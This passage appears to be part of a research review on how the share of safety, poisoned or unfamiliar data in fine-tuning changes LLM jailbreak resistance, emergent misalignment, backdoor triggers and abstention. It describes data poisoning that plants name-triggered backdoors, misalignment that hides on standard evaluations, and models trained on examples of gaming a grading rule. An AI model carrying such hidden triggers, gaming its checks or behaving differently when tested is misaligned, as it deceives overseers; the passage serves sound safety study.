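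Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of safety data for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Safety deteriorated from the start as the share of BeaverTails data grew, so there was no turning point. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced attack success, but larger shares in some cases raised it again, so the non-monotonic effect appeared in harmful compliance itself.

Of the results in these studies, the Aegis result most closely matches the idea that safety data can first help and then hurt safety. The evidence for it is weaker than for the steady curves, because the reversal appeared only in some cases and for a single fine-tuning task, and the published averages for fixed shares do not include a measure of variation between runs. Over-refusal, the other side of the trade-off, falls and then rises in the small Manacá sweep, and a later section tests whether that is noise.

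### Noisy labels

Label noise is the best-supported explanation for the BeaverTails result. A "safety" dataset can contain harmful requests paired with answers that comply. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the supposedly safe answer starts to suggest a method. The Llama model had refused this request before fine-tuning, so training on the example teaches it to abandon a correct refusal.

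The repairs in the table support this explanation. Keeping only confirmed refusals, balanced across types of harm, removed 31 of the 39 points that random BeaverTails examples added to the Llama model's attack success. For Qwen it removed 27 of 31 points, and for Mistral it turned an increase into a decrease. When each model rewrote the answers and the prompts stayed the same, the increase nearly disappeared for Llama and fell by about half for Qwen. Most of the damage must therefore have come from the answers, not from exposure to harmful requests.

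Pham and colleagues took about 3,000 harmful requests with unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset and had another model rewrite the answers as refusals. At every amount tested, training on these rewritten pairs reduced attack success more than training on BeaverTails pairs already labeled "safe". The "safe" label covers refusals but also helpful answers to harmless questions, which teach little about refusing.

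The effect of safety examples must depend partly on the rest of the mixture, not just on noise, because examples from the same source had very different effects with different main tasks. Random BeaverTails examples raised the Llama model's attack success rate from 16.5% to 79.2% when the main task was WinoGrande, a test of common sense. When the main task was translation, the rate barely changed, from 14.0% to 13.8%.

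A constant level of noise in the safety examples also better explains harm that begins with the first additions than an effect that reverses as more are added. If each random draw contains the same proportion of bad examples, a larger draw only adds more of the same mix. A reversal would be more likely if the bad examples came later. That could happen when researchers rank examples and add the best first, as DataRx does, because each increase in the safety share then adds weaker examples. A rising attack rate could then reflect the declining quality of the added examples rather than their number.

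### Narrow coverage

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Aegis reversal may also occur because the selected examples cover too few kinds of harm, so a model trained on more of them fits those kinds closely and fails to learn a broader boundary. They did not vary the coverage and number of examples separately to test this.

Training on a narrow selection of examples can change which harmful requests a model answers. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, one method of choosing 1,200 examples favoured long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Compared with random selection, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 19.7% to 11.8% on one jailbreak benchmark, but raised it from 1.7% to 5.8% on a benchmark of plain harmful requests. A safety measure could therefore worsen as a dataset grows, if the dataset also becomes more lopsided.

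Other results make narrow coverage less convincing as a general cause. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested models on topics and attack styles that were absent from the DPO data. About 2,000 training examples still reduced attack success by 10% to 30%. Aakanksha and colleagues found that training only on harms specific to a local culture reduced globally recognised harms by 77.8%, more than training on the global harms did.

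In experiments by Pham and colleagues, broad coverage also mattered less as the amount of data grew. With 150 examples, choosing evenly across types of harm rather than at random lowered attack success from 27.4% to 23.4%. With 1,000 examples, the drop was only from 7.1% to 6.4%, presumably because random samples of that size already covered most types. If narrow coverage were the main source of reversals, we would expect it to do more harm as the amount of data grew.

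### Surface cues

A model could also learn to refuse whatever resembles its training prompts. There is good evidence for this explanation, but it mainly accounts for over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, models trained on jailbreaks alone refused far more harmless lookalikes than control models trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the over-refusal.

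Stock refusals may encourage such shortcuts. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed, unrelated sentence. Within roughly 100 training steps, they reproduced either one almost perfectly, including on harmful prompts outside the training set. The models had learned to give the same output for many different prompts, which requires little attention to what each prompt asks for.

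A crude rule of this kind should lower attack success, because it triggers more refusals of every sort. It would raise attack success only if the model also learned that requests without the familiar cue are safe to answer, which is possible when task examples make up 99% of the data and never call for a refusal. In that case, attack success should rise mostly on harmful requests that look unlike the safety examples. Separate results for familiar and unfamiliar requests could test this.

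### Redundancy with existing refusals

Many safety examples teach a model to refuse requests it already refuses. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of such examples by dividing harmful Aegis prompts into ones a model already refused and ones it answered unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the answers could not differ in quality. Training on the prompts a model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success in all three models.

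DataRx turns this into a continuous score. It first averages a model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points at each layer. The refusal score of any prompt and answer is its cosine similarity to the refusal point minus its similarity to the harmful point, averaged over all layers. An example's priority is then

refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer.

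A high value means the dataset's answer refuses and the model's does not. In the insect example, the difference was −0.27 because the model's answer was the better refusal.

With 100 examples chosen from Aegis for the Llama model, ranking by this difference gave an average attack success rate of 0.7%, compared with 3.4% for ranking without the model's own answer. For BeaverTails, the rates were 3.2% and 6.7%. Both rankings favour clear refusals, so the improvement probably comes more from avoiding redundant examples than from avoiding bad labels.

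Redundancy among refusal examples explains why safety gains level off, but not why they would reverse. Another example of a refusal the model already gives should have little effect and should not teach compliance. It could do harm in a replacement sweep by displacing a more useful example. In an addition sweep, any harm would need another cause, such as bad labels or the extra training itself.

A decisive experiment would start with harmful requests on many topics, each paired with a checked refusal. Researchers would draw random subsets of increasing size, train several models on each, and report results for plain and disguised requests separately. If attack success still fell and then rose, noisy labels and declining quality could not be the cause. Repeating the sweep with the same number of examples from fewer topics would show whether narrow coverage makes the rise begin at a smaller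 subset size.

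## Fine-tuning experiments that vary misaligned or poisoned examples

The BeaverTails results suggest that a few harmful answers in a safety dataset can weaken refusals. Other researchers add bad examples deliberately and vary their share. In most results on ordinary prompts, harm grows with that share, as expected, and adding clean examples weakens the effect or leaves it unchanged. The exceptions involve prompts that contain a cue from the bad examples, such as a name or a formatting instruction. In some of these cases, the bad data had little effect until researchers added clean data.

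### How much bad data models tolerate

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples. They varied the share of incorrect examples from 10% to 90% by replacing correct examples with incorrect ones. The experiments covered code, finance, health and law. An automated judge scored the models' answers to general questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5.

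| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 0% |

The finance results show a threshold somewhere above 50% incorrect data, with no reversal. Ouyang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in safety, but these figures do not support that. The models' skill in the field they were trained on was more sensitive to incorrect data than their safety was. The share of coding answers that were poor or dangerous rose from 3% with 10% incorrect code to 49% with 90%. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on each mixture three times, but their tables do not show how much the runs differed.

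The threshold also depends on how long the model is trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Ouyang and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so a share that looked safe in their experiment might not be safe after longer training.

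*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found stronger misalignment in larger models and suggested that small ones may lack the capacity for it. However, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found that every model they trained on bad advice became misaligned, including models with only 1 to 14 billion parameters. The kind of bad data probably matters as well as model size.

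### Clean data can hide misalignment

The zeros for code in the table may reflect the choice of test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can behave well on standard questions and badly on questions that resemble its bad training data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. Poisonous dishes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes.

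The models answered eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a maritime one. After fine-tuning with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of those two questions.

Average misalignment on the maritime questions rose with the share of poisonous recipes. The main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any share, but the appendix shows some in GPT-4.1 even at 10%, and more in both models at higher shares. The clean recipes therefore only partly hid the behaviour. The experiment included no model trained on poisonous recipes alone, so it does not show how much of the hiding was due to the clean ones.

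Dubiński and colleagues tested more mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, average misalignment on standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure share | GPT-4o with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1 with the coding instruction |
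|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned after fine-tuning on data with 20% insecure code as on data with 90%. Ouyang and colleagues might have found harm from incorrect code too if their general questions had included a coding cue.

Average misalignment over the eight questions rose steadily with the insecure share, but on some individual questions the trend changed direction. On a question that offered the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment was highest at an intermediate share. With six training runs at three of the shares, the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers could pick out the peak and the trough after seeing results for eight questions at many shares.

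The order of the training data also mattered. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the misalignment rate with the coding instruction present fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

A consistent cue can hide misalignment even when the training data contains no clean examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice alone, with a formatting instruction in every prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a test question included the instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time when it did not. Adding clean medical advice barely changed either rate. But the dataset had only 423 clean examples for 1,247 harmful ones, so clean data never exceeded about a quarter of the mixture, and the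 experiment did not test heavier dilution.

### Clean data can strengthen a hidden behaviour

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides the main counterexample to the usual expectation. In the paper, a poisoned example pairs a trigger, such as a name in the prompt, with a response from a source that has an unwanted trait. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only with the trigger.

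In their main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model, without that instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then trained a fresh copy, the "student", on the lists, none of which contained any German, and asked it everyday questions. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that do not visibly show it.

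In a sweep that replaced clean lists with poisoned ones while keeping the total at 30,000, the student answered Michael in German 0% of the time when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and 0% when all were. In a second sweep, which added clean lists to a fixed set of 5,000 poisoned ones, the rate of German answers to Michael rose from 0% with no clean lists to 72.0% with 100,000. In both sweeps, students answered in English when the prompt did not mention Michael.

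More training does not explain the rise. A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when trained for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. The researchers did not repeat the check on training steps for the mixtures in between.

The reversal is far too large to be noise, but the location of the peak is uncertain. A second set of runs averaged 36.7% at a 30% poisoned share and peaked at a 35% share. Teachers instructed to answer in Spanish or French produced curves of the same shape.

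Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in experiments without a German-speaking teacher.

| Behaviour measured, with the trigger present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German, Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answers like a 19th-century person, Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
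| Wrong label from an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The 19th-century answers came from models that had learned obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. A person checked 220 answers that the automated judge had counted as 19th-century, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character. The true rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table, but such answers remained rare for other names.

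The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety. In the poisoned examples, an assistant gamed a grading rule under a system prompt in which its only stated goal was to pass the grading script. This system prompt is an inoculation prompt, like those O'Brien and colleagues tested. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt.

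Every training set had 970 examples, with poisoned examples replacing clean ones, so the amount of training was the same. Under the inoculation prompt, misalignment was 6.7% with only poisoned examples and 15.7% with 20% poisoned. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, so testing only the model trained entirely on poisoned examples would have missed most of the increase. Under the normal prompt, the model trained on the 20% mixture stayed at 4.5%. The researchers reported each run's worst result from five points in training, but this adds little to the rates, since it raised the rate for models trained on clean data alone only to 5.4%.

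In the image experiment, a small network learned to label handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labelled 7. The rest of the data included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%.

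Clean data had a different effect on the digits from 0 to 4. A network trained only on the poisoned images labeled these digits as sevens when they were patched, but it also labeled 83.5% of the unpatched ones as sevens. Adding clean images corrected the mistake on unpatched digits. Clean data therefore made the error depend more on the patch, but also spread it to digits that had never appeared with the patch in training.

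The evidence is limited to two small language models and a tiny image classifier, with data the researchers constructed. Nearly all the language experiments used LoRA. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped. The German trait also failed to transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method than the usual one.

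The effect also requires poisoned data that do little on their own. Clarke and colleagues found no such effect with risky financial advice, which made models misaligned without any clean data. When the advice carried no trigger, 1,500 examples produced misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 clean examples lowered this to 3.4% to 6.4%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Clean data therefore had the ordinary diluting effect when there was no trigger to learn. Earlier work had found that GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, adopted the 19th-century character from the old bird names alone, so capable models may need less clean data to learn such a trait.

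### Which clean data matter

In the misalignment experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 20% and replaced the clean examples with standard datasets.

| Clean examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
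| Mathematics problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

The effect was strongest when clean examples resembled the poisoned ones in everything except the trigger and the trait. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, no student answered in German. In the bird experiment, the modern names of the same birds worked better than the names of other birds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 60.1% and about 40%.

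The trigger was necessary. Removing the names from every example reduced German answers to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some that had exceeded 90%. The clean data must therefore help the model connect the trait with the trigger.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger, so poisoned data alone cannot show which of the two predicts the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the trigger is the better predictor.

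The model uses these quantities:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones.
- θ is the strength of the trait in the source of the poisoned examples. In the clean examples it is zero.
- t and g are the parts of the trait that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger.
- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
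- a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or to the trigger. The resistance has the same effect as a extra examples of the task alone and c extra examples of the trigger alone, all without the trait.

On average, the student chooses t and g to minimise

n_p(θ − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, and the second is the error on clean ones. The last two keep the student close to the original model. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

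n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q n_c)t = cg.

So t equals cg/(a + q n_c), and the unexplained part of the trait, θ − t − g, equals cg/n_p. Adding the three parts gives θ = g[1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]. An everyday question can contain the trigger but not the training task, so the student shows only g. The fraction of the trait that it shows is therefore

L = g/θ = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a network represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name. With no clean data, c/(a + q n_c) becomes c/a, which is large, so the student attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. With very few poisoned examples, c/n_p is large instead. When the total number of examples is fixed, L is highest at a poisoned share that keeps both terms small.

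The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 30,000 examples in total.

| Poisoned share | L when q = 1 | L when q = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The formula reproduces the rise and fall, but not the location of the peak. If a is small enough to ignore, L peaks at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q is 1. A peak at 30% would require a q of (0.3/0.7)², or about 0.18, which is hard to justify for the number lists because their clean and poisoned prompts differed only in the name. The bird experiment's rates were highest at poisoned shares between 2% and 15%, which would require a q of about 0.03 or less. A measured rate that increases with L peaks at the same share as L, even if the two are not proportional.

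Other results conflict with the formula. Gemma learned the German trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones, even though L cannot exceed a/(a + c), or 0.03, without clean data. In another experiment, the teacher misbehaved only for Michael. The student trained on its lists was misaligned 70% of the time with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% of the time with 150,000 of each. With the constants above and q = 1, the formula predicts a rise from 0.75 to 0.98.

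Measurements of the students' internal activations support the basic idea better. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each student's activations in the direction associated with answering in German. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names, too small to produce German answers. In a student trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean lists, the shift was 600 for prompts with Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. Evidently, the poisoned lists had taught a weak version of the trait that applied to almost any prompt, and the clean lists concentrated it on the trigger. This comparison covered only one student of each kind.

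### The number of bad examples and their share

Souly and colleagues found in pretraining experiments that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. Other research has found that the share matters. Clarke and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of preference data, a general backdoor did not form when the poisoned share was below about 5%.

The German experiment shows that both can matter. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the trait only when there were enough poisoned ones.

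| Poisoned lists | Share of data | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The same share or number of poisoned lists can have very different effects in datasets of different sizes, so neither is enough to predict the result. When 2.5% of the lists were poisoned, Gemma never answered in German after training on 30,000 lists, but in a single run with 100,000 lists it answered in German 92.0% of the time. Training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German answers, but training on the same number with 100,000 clean lists produced a rate of 72.0%.

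The regression model accounts for part of this pattern. As the amount of clean data increases, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), an upper limit set by the number of poisoned examples. With c = 1,500, this limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.77 for 5,000.

An addition sweep can also have a turning point when poisoned examples are scarce. With 500 poisoned lists, German answers reached 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues link the decline to training in small batches. With 200,000 clean lists, most batches contained no poisoned list. The regression model has no batches, so it cannot produce this decline.

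### Equal shares with unequal effects

Two datasets with the same number and share of bad examples can produce different amounts of harm. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to general questions misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the change it would make to the model with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely.

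Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The researchers repeated each experiment with 12 training runs. When they trained on only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which examples they chose. This range is wider than many of the differences between shares in the sweeps above.

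The total amount of bad advice also had a slightly non-monotonic effect. A random 1% of the examples caused little misalignment, while a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Paulo and colleagues do not explain the decline. Larger sets also involved more training steps, but the influence results barely changed when the researchers repeated examples to keep the number of steps constant.

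The most harmful examples are hard to identify in advance. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. A standard harmfulness classifier also did worse than the influence estimates. Rankings computed on other models generally worked less well for Olmo than its own ranking did. The same mixture may therefore harm one model but not another.

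## Fine-tuning experiments on honesty and abstention

The bad examples above contained wrong or harmful answers, but correct answers can also make a model less truthful if they state facts it did not learn in pretraining. Developers can add questions whose right answer is "I don't know", but the model may then give that answer too often. As one kind of data takes a larger share, most of the experiments below show a steady change in one measure or a trade-off between two, and none shows a clean turning point in honesty.

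### Three measures of honesty

"Honesty" can mean that a model avoids false statements, that it abstains when it doesn't know the answer, or that it does not agree with a user when the evidence contradicts them. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may know the right answer but still agree with a user who prefers a wrong one, which researchers call sycophancy.

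Researchers often measure false statements with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response as abstention if it refrains from directly answering the question, even if it points out what makes the question unanswerable. To measure sycophancy, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) adds a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and counts how often the model picks it.

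Frequent abstention can make the same model look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the measure. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested several current models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance. GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8% correctly when it had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was an option, it abstained on 96.4% of the questions and answered 98.4% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, was therefore 3.5%.

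### Facts that are new to the model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They sorted the facts into four categories by how often the model was right, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category, using the same number of examples each time.

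| Training facts | Before fine-tuning | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

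Early stopping ends training when accuracy on separate development questions is highest, here after 5 to 10 passes through the data. Most of the harm from unknown facts came after that point. Test accuracy was highest after training on facts the model sometimes got right, so it peaked at an intermediate level of familiarity. But this result compares kinds of data and does not show a turning point in the proportion of any one kind.

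Gekhman and colleagues also replaced increasing shares of the known facts with unknown ones. Accuracy fell as the unknown share grew, however long they trained. They then removed the unknown facts and trained on the remaining known facts alone. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the drop in accuracy came from having fewer known examples. After 50 passes, the models trained without the unknown facts were more accurate, so by then the unknown facts were themselves reducing accuracy.

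The reason for the delay is that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A simple regression summarises the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. In an evenly split set, learning every unknown example should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy with that set fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. One measure reversed direction as training continued, but at any fixed training length, a larger unknown share only lowered accuracy.

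Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same rise and fall in three newer models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data and ended at 78%. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%.

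The decline was largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, the model still learned the new facts but lost only about 2 points from its peak. When they trained only the attention layers, the model kept 93% accuracy on the old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. A stopping point chosen for one training method may therefore be wrong for another.

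### Finer sweeps of unknown facts

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions. In separate runs, they replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the known people in one type of question with unknown people, while the other three types used only known people.

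Accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply, with no recovery. When all the birth-year questions were about unknown people, for example, accuracy on known people's birth years dropped from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions also fell, from 19.9% to 17.9%. Repeating the experiment with real facts produced the same pattern.

In a second version of the sweep, Dang and colleagues removed the remaining known examples of the affected type, and accuracy collapsed even at low replacement rates. At a 20% rate, unknown facts made up 5% of all training data in the first version and about 6% in the second, so the overall share cannot explain the difference. They conclude that unfamiliar facts do more harm when they make up all the examples of a type than when the same number are mixed with familiar ones. The second version also gave the model less practice on that type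 of question, which could account for part of the drop in accuracy.

The order of the training data also mattered. A model trained on unknown facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the data, did nearly as well on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in shuffled order gave worse results.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the test to long answers. They broke each training answer into separate factual claims, asked the base model about each claim in several ways, and labelled it known if the model recalled it consistently. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the claims were known. The table shows results for two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for biographies, and the other, WildHalu, covers a wider range of subjects.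 The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Test and known share | Claims that were true | Number of true claims | Prompts declined | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Biographies, 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 8.8 |
| Biographies, 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 9.4 |
| WildHalu, 0% | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 | 9.3 |
| WildHalu, 50% | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 | 12.8 |
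| WildHalu, 100% | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 | 13.4 |

The number of true claims peaked on both tests when known claims made up 50% of the training data. The model trained only on known claims made the most true claims per prompt it answered, but it declined far more prompts. The peak therefore reflects a trade-off between how many true claims a model makes when it answers and how often it answers.

The number of false claims was also highest at a 50% known share, at roughly 6,500 for biographies compared with 5,700 at 0% and 2,500 at 100%. The length of the training answers could have contributed to these patterns, because the answers averaged 12.6 claims at 0%, 13.8 at 50% and 16.5 at 100%. Nearly all the improvement in truthfulness came between 50% and 100%.

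### Unanswerable questions

To teach a model to abstain, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question in their evenly split training set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. After 50 passes over the training set, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%.

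In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) varied the share of unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had made models less willing to abstain. One 7-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number.

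The table compares training with none and with 10%. Accuracy is a simple average over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable word problems | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
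| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

For the three larger models, a 10% share greatly increased justified abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model did not abstain reliably until the share reached 30%. Higher shares reduced accuracy further. At 50%, accuracy had fallen from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from about 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Justified abstention traded off against accuracy, and neither measure clearly reversed direction as the share increased.

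The reward used in training explains much of this trade-off. A model received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and c the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. The expected reward is (1 − u)c for answering and u for abstaining, so abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever c is below u/(1 − u).

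If a model cannot distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, u is the unanswerable share of the training data. At a 10% share, the model does best to abstain on any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 30%, that threshold rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should abstain on everything. Real models can partly distinguish the two, so they lose less, but a larger share still favours abstaining on hard problems.

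Song and colleagues argue that their models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because abstention carried over from mathematics to factual questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested answerable questions only in mathematics. Every factual question was unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to all of them would have scored 100%. Adding answerable factual questions would show whether the models abstained selectively.

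Other sweeps also found trade-offs:

- *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied how many had "I don't know" as their answer. As more questions kept their real answers, both correct answers and false ones became more common.
- *Omni-Persona* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and sound. As the mixture went from no unanswerable questions to roughly equal numbers of both kinds, correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, but the model recalled less on answerable questions. A fairly small share gave the better balance, which depends on how one weighs the two measures.
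- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead of the data. A 2-billion-parameter model went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, so the best data share probably depends on the reward too.

### Learning to guess and learning to abstain

When a training answer relies on facts the model has not learned, the model can match it only by guessing or memorising. *R-Tuning* (2023) attributes hallucination to this mismatch between the training data and the model's knowledge, since ordinary instruction tuning makes a model complete an answer whether or not it has the knowledge.

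Becker and colleagues' results fit this account. All three of their training sets contained the same 302 examples of declining to answer, plus 1,777 ordinary answers whose content varied. The number of biographies the model declined to write rose from 4 to 214 when the ordinary answers contained only known claims. The share of abstention examples was constant, so the content of the ordinary answers must have determined how much the model learned from the abstention examples.

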